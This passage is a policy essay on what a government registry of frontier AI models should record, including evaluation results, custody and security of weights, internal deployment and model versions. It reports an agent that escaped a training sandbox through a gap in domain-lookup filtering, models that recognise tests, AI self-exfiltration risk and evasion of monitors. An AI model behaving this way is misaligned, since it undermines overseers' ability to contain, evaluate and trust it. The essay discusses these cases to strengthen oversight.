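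Outside evaluators face this problem too. Anthropic also reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had seen no egregious misconduct in early testing. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An entry that recorded only "no misconduct found" would leave out the more important half of that result. Developers should report how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, although a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

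Developers sometimes don't know whether a model has a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each warned that they could not rule out certain dangerous abilities in their models. The registry form should therefore accept "could not rule out" as well as "dangerous" and "not dangerous", so that companies aren't pushed to claim certainty they don't have.

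Even a good evaluation result goes out of date, because it applies to one version of the model with the tools available at the time. A jump in capability should count as a reason to update the entry.

### What should stay out of the file

Leaked scores would do limited harm, though they might help an attacker choose the most useful model. Leaked transcripts would be more dangerous, because if testers switch off the safeguards and ask for help with a virus, the answers may contain instructions that somebody could follow. If leaked red-teaming results described successful ways around a model's safeguards, attackers could use them to misuse the model until the developer fixed the weaknesses.

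*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much developers tell outside evaluators about their internal tests. At a minimum, developers would provide statements about those tests, including any conflicting results. Full disclosure would add complete reports, red-teaming transcripts and an analysis of how well the safeguards work. Evaluators could then check the methods and catch misleading results, but they would also hold hazardous material. The paper suggests removing nonessential sensitive details and restricting who can read the riskiest reports.

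McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer omit sensitive details from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A registry could similarly hold the scores, the seven facts and the independent body's statement, while the transcripts stayed with the developer or in a more secure government laboratory. The statement should specify what the body examined, because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean anything from reading a summary to repeating the test.

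### Whether filing would discourage testing

A duty to file results could lead developers to run fewer tests, because the results may become evidence for a lawsuit or a stricter rule. Under both the Commerce draft and McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a company reports the tests it has conducted, so a company that never tests its model for bioweapons knowledge has no result to report.

There is little direct evidence that having to report results discourages developers from testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluations by outsiders with inside access to a developer, warns that extra demands and disclosure risks may make companies less willing to take part. But that warning concerns voluntary assessments with published findings, and a confidential filing required of every competitor should deter companies less. Developers also have their own reasons to test.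 They need to know what they are selling, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The paper proposes giving developers narrow rights to remove information, while evaluators keep control of the text and explain whether any removal affects their conclusions. It cites the Frontier Risk Report by the evaluator METR, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared nonpublic information without requiring approval of the final text. This is encouraging, although METR removed some supporting context without publicly marking each omission.

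To encourage reporting, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. Commercially sensitive details about training would go only to the government. Access to shared information might attract smaller developers that want to learn from leading developers' tests, but the leading developers would have less to gain.

The simplest remedy is to require some testing, as the EU does. If a developer must file either a result or "not tested" for each main danger, it can no longer keep its entry clean by skipping the test. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a registry could apply the same principle to bad test results. This protection should cover only the reporting. A developer that found its model could help build a weapon and released it without adequate safeguards should still be held accountable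 for the release.

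## Who holds the model weights and how they are protected

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model can withdraw the model only if it controls every copy of the weights. The hypothetical model's weights take up about a terabyte if all its parameters are active, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that drive and enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

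### Possession as a separate field

Under the Commerce draft in the Federal Register, companies would have answered questions about the "ownership and possession" of their model weights and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect them. The draft did not define possession. The owner may sell or license the weights, but any organisation that possesses them can run or copy them, or have them stolen. Several organisations may hold weights that one developer owns.

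| Where the hypothetical model might be | Usable copy of the weights? | What the developer can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre | Yes | Shut the model down |
| A cloud company's machines | Depends on who can decrypt the weights | Shut it down, perhaps with the host's help |
| A licensee's own servers | Usually | Demand deletion under the contract |
| A government customer's closed network | Usually | Ask for deletion, with no way to check |
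| An outside tester with online access | No | Cut off access |
| The public, after the developer publishes the weights | Yes | Nothing |

A workable definition would count an organisation as possessing the weights if it could make a copy that runs. A cloud company that stores only encrypted files and lacks the key would not qualify. But the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host may be able to read them then. Confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the machine's owner even during use, can prevent this.

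The form should also distinguish having a copy of the weights from having permission to use the model, because a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts but can't stop someone who has copied the weights from using them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give CAISI access to unreleased models, which they can do without handing over the weights. The distinction mattered in April, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

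Outside holders have already leaked important models without anyone needing to break into the developer's systems. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and a Mistral model, which a customer's employee leaked in January 2024.

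Each extra holder adds to the risk. If each of five holders independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

Developers that follow the EU Code of Practice already have most of the information for this field. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. A government registry needs the name and country of each outside organisation with a copy of the weights, the reason it has one, and whether the developer can disable that copy remotely. It doesn't need the list of devices, which would be valuable to a thief.

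### Questions about openness

McKernon and colleagues would make openness a field of its own. In their proposal, McKernon and colleagues ask five questions:

- What licence covers the model, and what does it let the public copy, modify, distribute or sublicense?
- Do users have access to the weights?
- Do they have access to the training data?
- Do they have access to the source code of the model or of the training algorithms?
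- Are any individual components open in one of these ways?

The five answers sort models into three classes. A model is closed-source if users can't get the weights, data or code of any significant component, open-weights if they can get the weights but not the code, and open-source if they can get both. A model with public code but secret weights fits none of these classes, and a model can count as open-source even if its training data is secret. The registry should therefore store the five answers and treat the class as a convenient label.

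The registry should record the date the developer published the model's weights. Before that date, officials who learn of a dangerous ability can ask the developer to restrict the model, but afterwards they can only warn likely victims and strengthen other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

McKernon and colleagues expect that open models may need stricter testing before release, partly because users can easily train away their safeguards. They also give the opposing arguments that openness lets outsiders find faults and keeps a few companies from holding all the power. Officials need the registry to record which models are open whichever side is right, since they would also need this information to apply a rule that favours open models.

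### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each is meant to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
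| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except in production, eight layers |

RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop these operations, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it.

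Two competent reviewers could give the same company different RAND security levels, particularly above SL2. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

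A security level for the weights doesn't cover the developer's training methods, which a thief could use to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives these methods a separate five-level scale because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### Recording a level and who confirmed it

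McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers describe their security measures and that governments adopt a standard scale, possibly RAND's. A registry that uses such a scale can omit most of the description.

| Item | Possible entry for the hypothetical model |
|---|---|
| Level the developer is aiming for | RAND SL3 |
| Level confirmed | RAND SL2 |
| Copies examined | Both of the developer's data centres and one licensee |
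| Who confirmed it | An outside firm, which the developer paid |
| How | Six weeks of testing, with access to staff and system designs |
| Date | March 2026 |

The registry should record the security level a developer has reached separately from the level it is aiming for, because a developer could otherwise report its target as though it had reached it. The level reported as reached should be that of the least secure copy of the weights. RAND points out that a less secure extra copy gives thieves a way around otherwise comprehensive defences, so a developer whose data centres are at SL4 but whose licensee is at SL2 should report SL2.

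Brundage (2026) proposes independent auditing of frontier developers with four levels of assurance. A registry could record an audit's assurance level beside the security level to show how thoroughly the security level was checked.

### What the EU Code and California's frameworks require

Signatories to the EU Code must name the attackers that their security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these must include outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These outsiders have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Signatories must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3.

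The Model Report must describe all security measures, how they meet the goal, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's report. Signatories must attach any available reports from outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality duties. But the Code calls for outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer that trusts its own security team may have none to attach.

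The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but a developer's duty to protect an older model can therefore end when a competitor releases the weights of a more capable one.

The frameworks published under California's SB 53 must cover the security of unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that developers must defend against or list the measures they must take. Developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so a company may cite RAND but doesn't have to.

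METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could address both sets of rules. It sets RAND SL3 as the security goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, though METR cautions that its example measures may not be enough. A framework that adopted this goal would give officials much more information than SB 53 requires.

Actual frameworks are often less specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI became more complete as American and European deadlines approached, but sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. It credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

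### What developers claim and what reviewers have found

Anthropic uses its own scale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that the company deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list resembles RAND's SL3, but the assessment criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it will devote to security.

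Google DeepMind's framework refers directly to RAND's scale. According to AI Lab Watch, it recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, including roughly SL4 for models that can do AI research almost without people. AI Lab Watch objects that these are recommendations rather than commitments, and that the company gives no details that would make them credible. The recommendations also cover only future models, so they don't show what level the company has reached.

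The best recent evidence on companies' actual security levels is second-hand. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that both companies are "at or just below" SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed them below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3.

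All three accounts imply that a capable state could probably steal the weights. They differ on whether the two companies fully meet the security level for stopping criminals and insiders, which Anthropic's own standard appears to aim for. A registry entry recording each company's confirmed level would settle this disagreement without revealing their defences.

An overall estimate can also hide a basic failing. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, a security researcher says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 measures already rule this out, so a company that allows it does not meet the SL2 benchmark, however well it protects its data centres.

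### Informing officials without helping a thief

Officials learn nothing from a statement that a developer uses "industry-leading security", because any developer can write that. A full account of which systems guard the weights, who can reach them and which weaknesses remain would let officials judge the protection, but it would also spare a thief who obtained it months of reconnaissance. Governments sometimes accept that risk. McKernon and colleagues note, for example, that nuclear power plants must give their security plans to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, a nuclear regulator inspects plants and enforces security rules, while the staff of a basic registry might only store the plans.

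An independent auditor would examine the defences and send the registry a certificate giving only the security level, scope and date, which would keep the details out of the government's files. The main weakness is that auditors want the companies they judge to hire them again. Auditing methods are also not yet settled. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rank the field's needs, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. One of Irregular's founders also co-wrote RAND's report on security levels. This overlap shows how few specialists there are. It doesn't discredit RAND's scale, but it is a good reason for the government to approve the auditors and set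 their methods.

Officials could instead read the security plans at the company's offices and take away only their conclusion. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners could question engineers and watch a test, which would make it harder for a company to keep misleading them. Placing two examiners at each of 15 companies would require 30 people with rare skills, and each would be another insider whom a foreign state could try to recruit. A basic registry would also need new legal powers to send examiners.

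The least burdensome option is to require a notice only when protection falls, for example when a developer loses track of a copy or switches off a layer of security. The EU Code already requires signatories to report a theft of weights within five days of learning that their model was involved, but that report comes after the weights have been stolen. An earlier notice could give officials time to help. Anyone who intercepted it would also learn that the weights were unusually easy to steal, so developers would need a secure channel and should leave out technical details. Notices alone aren't enough, because officials need to know the starting level of protection, and the absence of a notice could mean either that nothing has changed or that nobody has noticed a change.

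For most developers, the registry should record a certified security level and require them to report any drop in it. On-site inspection should be kept for the most capable models and for certificates that are in doubt. The recorded levels need some protection, since a leaked list would show thieves which companies have the weakest security. The government could publish only whether each developer meets the required minimum, and withhold that result while a company that falls short fixes its security.

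## Deployment plans and use inside the company

A registry could record how customers will use a model and how the developer uses it internally. A deployment field could contain eight items about customer use.

| Item | Possible entry for the hypothetical model | Fact or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Office work and programming | Fact about the developer's purpose, forecast of what customers will do |
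| Release date | March 15, 2027 | Forecast until release |
| Form of access | App and programming interface; weights kept private | Forecast until release |
| Countries | United States, Canada and the EU | Forecast until release |
| Expected users | 20 million within six months | Forecast |
| Power to act without supervision | Up to eight hours per task; can run code and send email but not spend money | Fact about the settings, which customers may change |
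| Safeguards | Filters that block help with weapons and hacking | Fact once installed |
| Monitoring after release | Software scans every conversation and staff read the suspicious ones | Forecast until release |

For the first item, McKernon and colleagues would require a few plain sentences on what the model does and what it is mainly for, along with any major alternative uses the developer found during development. The alternative uses are more informative than the main purpose, which will rarely distinguish one frontier model from another because nearly every developer could write "general-purpose assistant". For example, if staff find that the hypothetical model is unusually good at spotting flaws in the software that runs power stations, the officials who protect power stations would want to know.

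The field for form of access can use the categories in a draft statute by Ball: downloadable weights, full open-source release, hosted access (through an app or a programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their own software), and distribution on users' devices. These categories don't separate a hosted model that anyone can use from one that only a few chosen companies can use, so the field should also record who is eligible.

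Many people will use the model through another company's product, and the developer can't list all of these products in advance. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would require anyone who builds on a covered model to link to the original developer's disclosures, according to Alston & Bird. Officials investigating a product could then trace it to the model's registry entry.

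The more a model can do without supervision, the more can go wrong before a person notices. An agent that takes one action a minute will take 480 in an eight-hour task. Officials need to know the longest unsupervised period the developer allows and which actions require a person's approval, so the developer should report both instead of writing only that the model "has agentic capabilities."

A registry should treat forecasts differently from facts, because a developer can change its plans for good reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Any completion date filed earlier for that run would have become wrong, and a penalty for missing it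 would have given OpenAI a reason to go ahead with the run.

The form should label each forecast as a forecast, record its date and keep the old version if the developer changes it. A forecast should count as false only if the developer didn't believe it at the time. If a company wrote "no plans to publish the weights" in May and published them in June, an investigator could compare the entry with the company's internal documents from May.

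The expected number of users is the least useful of the eight items. It would change few decisions before release, and the actual number after release would better indicate how many people an incident might affect.

### Before training, before internal deployment or before release

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before a developer gives members of the public access to a model. Their first reason is that earlier entries would be less accurate, since a developer that registers before training can't yet report test results or the compute it will use for later training. Early registration would also produce entries for many models that never reach the public, as happened with some of the GPT-3 family, and would annoy developers who are only experimenting. Release is also when a huge range of people gain access to a model, and some of them will find uses that the developer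 did not anticipate.

They concede that a model can do harm before the registration date they recommend, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. They also cite American rules that require drugs to be registered before clinical trials, pesticides to be registered before manufacture, and nuclear facilities to be reviewed from the design phase. The common principle, they say, is that a product should be registered before it can harm the public. Applied to AI, that principle favours earlier registration. Their case for waiting is practical, since early registration would need more government staff and more cooperation from developers. They say governments should move towards it in the long term.

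Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, makes the case for earlier notice. The paper builds on a promise by sixteen companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess their models' risks throughout development, including before and during training where appropriate. Belfield proposes that companies share eight kinds of information before a frontier training run, with the public or only with their home governments. Four concern compute, datasets, computing clusters and security. The others are:

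- when training should begin and end
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it will come near a danger threshold
- how the developer will watch for unexpected abilities during training
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Governments used to learn about a new model from the company's announcement. With a few months' warning, public testing institutes could keep staff free for when training ends, and security agencies could help protect the training cluster from spies. Schools and job centres could prepare too, although they couldn't learn much about what to prepare for from a training date alone.

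Belfield also argues that officials could check the forecasts against one another, because a run's length, compute, dataset and expected ability should be roughly in proportion. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model forecast 1.2×10^26 operations but only 10^13 training tokens. The six-operations formula would then imply 2×10^12 active parameters, four times the real number, and officials could ask which figure was wrong. An early filing would also make promises easier to check. Officials could compare the two entries and see, for example, that the developer had planned eight weeks of outside testing but allowed only one.

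Internal deployment falls between these two dates. By then the developer has a working model and some test results, but its staff do not yet depend on the model. The moment is hard to define because researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, offers a usable test. It counts a model as internally deployed when the model performs "privileged tasks", which shape the company's own research, development or infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models.

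The test applies whether or not customers can also use the model. Some earlier papers covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under that definition, a developer could end its reporting duties by releasing the model, even if the model kept writing the code for its successor.

### Two models that a release-day registry could have missed

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to selected organisations. A registry tied to public release would have included the model only if those organisations counted as "members of the public", the phrase that McKernon and colleagues use. Anthropic could have argued that handpicked partners are not the public, and officials could have replied that the rule is meant to cover models that outsiders can use. The wording supports Anthropic's reading, so the model might well have been missing from the registry despite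 what Charnock and colleagues call a significant leap in its hacking abilities.

SB 53 defines deployment better. It treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Organisations that used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software were not mainly evaluating the model, so their access should count. A registry that used this definition would have had an entry for Mythos Preview by April.

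That entry would still have come after much internal use. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic allowed itself 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before that wide use began. If Anthropic had had to register the model before deploying it internally, officials would have known about it by then and could still have asked whether 24 hours was enough.

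The OpenAI case happened earlier in development, during training. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent working on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups, which turn web addresses into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1.

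A registry tied to public release would not have contained this model. One tied to internal deployment probably wouldn't have either, because the model was still in training and there is no sign that staff were using it for their own work. Only registration before training would have covered it, and only if the planned run was above the compute threshold.

| First registration | What the developer can report | Mythos Preview in the registry? | OpenAI's research model in the registry? |
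|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans and forecasts | Yes, if above the threshold | Yes, if above the threshold |
| Before internal deployment | Early test results, internal tasks and safeguards | Yes | Probably not |
| Before public release | Full test results and release plans | Unclear | No |

A registry entry probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An official who read those assumptions beforehand could have asked who had tested the filter, but would probably not have found the gap. An entry would have been more useful afterwards, by telling officials how large the model was, what it could do and whom to call. OpenAI and Anthropic both published a lot about these models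 voluntarily, so a registry would matter more for a developer that disclosed little.

Internal deployment deserves its own entry because it can reveal problems that earlier evaluations miss. In July, OpenAI described another of its models, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Officials could not have learned of this behaviour from a plan filed before training or from the earlier evaluation results.

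A registry could collect each entry in stages rather than on a single date. A developer could file a page of plans before training, add the model's internal tasks and safeguards when it first does privileged work, and complete the entry before outsiders get access. McKernon and colleagues worry about accuracy, but that problem shrinks if the first filing contains only forecasts. A developer could close the entry for an abandoned model with one line. The remaining drawback is that officials would receive notices about some models that developers later abandon.

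### Four kinds of information about internal use

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions, in four categories, about models a company uses internally. They think outsiders need the answers because a faulty or compromised model could introduce weaknesses into the company's code or spoil the training data for later models.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones; its share of the company's internal computing | Early sign of a jump in ability | Competitors learn of a new model and speed up their own work |
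| Usage | Its tasks; how long it works without a person steering it | Shows how far an accident could spread | Reveals research methods |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows whether anyone could misuse the model from inside | Companies look less hard for faults they would have to report |

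They would start with four of the questions: what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.

The share of agents' changes that a human reviews can be misleading on its own. Suppose the developer's agents propose 960 changes a day and one engineer approves them all in an eight-hour shift. The developer could truthfully report that a human reviews 100% of the changes, though each gets an average of 30 seconds. The registry should also record the number of changes per reviewer and the share that reviewers reject.

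There is some evidence that outside scrutiny finds real problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But Rein had access to the system, while registry staff would have only a written description. The paper accepts that such reports are hard to verify without access, but says developers have only weak incentives to mislead because others can later check their published claims. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of why companies might want to hide weak safeguards. Occasional inspections like Rein's would be better protection than the written record alone.

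### SB 53's summaries and the proposal to track automated research

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's law calls for similar confidential summaries, according to Charnock and colleagues. In both states, a developer's published framework must also cover the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

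SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must include about internal use, so a developer could apparently leave out which models it uses and for what. It is also unclear whether a model still in training, like OpenAI's in September, is in "internal use". The EU Code of Practice is more specific. It requires the Model Report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But developers file that report for models they are bringing to market, so a model that stays inside the company may not have one.

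In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that ARI made the proposal while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

ARI had proposed a version of this idea in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The proposal would cover developers that have begun training a model of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report to the federal government on the automation of their AI research each quarter, and promptly after any major change. ARI gives automated research its own filing for three reasons. Automated research could speed up progress on every other dangerous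 ability, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and companies with reasons for secrecy hold most of the evidence on whether AI can rapidly improve itself.

The main measure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity, which auditors could check against the company's computing records. Developers' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that the AI replaced, would only supplement it. This order of priority is sensible. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, but an official would struggle to check that figure.

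However, a share can hide growth. If a developer doubles its computing capacity and still uses 20% of it for autonomous research, the amount of autonomous research doubles while the reported share stays the same. The filing should also include the total.

ARI would also require developers to report what share of the AI's outputs people examine and how that review compares with a set test of meaningful oversight. The test covers whether people can step in before the company uses an output, whether they have enough information to judge it, and whether outputs arrive slowly enough to check properly, so a review that gives an engineer 30 seconds per change would presumably fail.

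### What developers could object to

Some of the strongest objections concern competitors. Belfield notes that companies may regard training dates and compute as commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate costs, predict a release and bring forward its own. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company publicly reported moving a large share of its computing power to internal research, other companies could feel pushed to do the same. These are good reasons to keep the information confidential, at least until release. They are weaker reasons to withhold it from the government, though a leak would do the same damage. ARI would keep its filings confidential and publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

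Belfield answers the complaint about paperwork by pointing out that companies already know a frontier training run's dates, location and expected compute before they start it. This is convincing for a notice before training but less so for internal use, because a company may run many versions of a model across many teams without a central list. Charnock and colleagues expect making that list to be most of the work, but they did not estimate the staff time or cost. They also acknowledge that some of the benchmarks they suggest are difficult and expensive to run reliably.

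Details of safeguards are riskier to share. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help an outside attacker, or a model with unintended goals if it gained access to the text. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish a general account and give the details to regulators or trusted testers through secure channels. A registry needs even less detail. It could record that monitoring exists, what share of the model's activity it covers, and who last tried to defeat it and when, without disclosing its design.

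Companies may also fear the consequences of reporting honestly. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality protects a developer from bad publicity but not from a regulator who dislikes the report's contents. ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, although the findings could lead to stricter reporting or count as evidence that the company broke its own framework. As with evaluation results, those consequences could discourage developers from investigating too closely, so the form should require a company to disclose if it has never measured how long its agents run unsupervised.

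## Which changes to a model call for a new or revised entry

A developer can keep changing a model long after filing its first entry. It can fine-tune the weights, let the model reason for longer before answering, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and offer several of the resulting versions at once. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that the name now covers at least fifty. Requiring a complete entry for each version would give officials too many near-duplicates to read, but an entry that was never revised would soon describe a model that nobody uses any more.

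### One set of weights under two names

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

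Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the pair's predecessors from June, show that safeguards can change what users get from the same weights. Fable 5 redirected some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most users would rarely have noticed a difference.

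Two separate entries for such a pair would repeat the same size, training compute and training data, and an official counting entries would think that Anthropic had trained two frontier models. A single undivided entry would hide the differences in safeguards and in who can use each version. The registry should therefore have one entry with a line for each version. The EU Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, similarly requires a Model Report to describe the versions on the market or in use, including how their safeguards and risks differ.

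Each version's line should also name any other model that answers in its place. If a user received dangerous chemistry advice while using Fable 5, Opus 4.8 may have written it. In that case, an investigator who read only Fable 5's test results would be studying the wrong model.

It is harder to decide whether Fable 5.2 belongs in Fable 5's entry or needs its own. The version number isn't enough to decide this, because a developer can give a newly trained model a minor version number or a lightly fine-tuned one a new name. Existing proposals and laws contain four tests that could help, but the tests often give different results.

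### Model families and the 20% test

McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models into a family that shares one entry. They take the idea from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. The family's entry would describe its most capable version on each of four measures: size, training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities such as hacking. A developer that adds a version would complete all the fields only if the version exceeds the family's previous best by 20% on one of these measures. Otherwise it would report only the version's name.

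Using one entry for several versions of a model saves a lot of paperwork, and officials would see the versions that matter most. However, the entry could mix figures from different versions, such as the largest version's parameter count and a smaller one's hacking score, and so describe a model that doesn't exist. The form should therefore show which version each figure belongs to.

The 20% test is easy to apply to compute but works badly for test scores. A score above about 83% cannot rise by 20%, because the maximum is 100%. Yet improvements near the top of the scale can matter a lot. If a model's success rate on each step of a task rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 90%. Near the bottom, a model that goes from one right answer to two on a 50-question test has doubled its score, possibly by luck.

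McKernon and colleagues also suggest a fixed score as a trigger, such as 80% on a test of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. A fixed score avoids both problems if the developer sets it before testing and the test has enough questions. They acknowledged in 2024 that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

Their proposal also has a time limit. A version released more than two years after the family's first registration would need a new family, because better methods make a model more capable at the same size and compute. (An earlier passage suggests requiring a complete submission after three years, but the two-year rule would always apply first.) But methods can improve a lot in two years. At the eight-month halving rate they cite, a developer that trained a fresh model with the same compute after 23 months would benefit from about seven times the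 original compute. Unless a capability test detected the improvement, the developer could report only the new version's name. Requiring a new entry for every new pretraining run would fix this.

Developers would also have a reason to put all their models in one family. McKernon and colleagues would address this by requiring every version in a family to meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. If one version became dangerous enough to need stronger security, the others would need it too, so a developer would want to keep its harmless models in a separate family. This would work well once the law imposed strict requirements on dangerous models. But McKernon and colleagues advise against including mandatory standards in the registry itself, so at first a developer would have little reason not to group all its models together.

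### The EU's one-third test for outside companies

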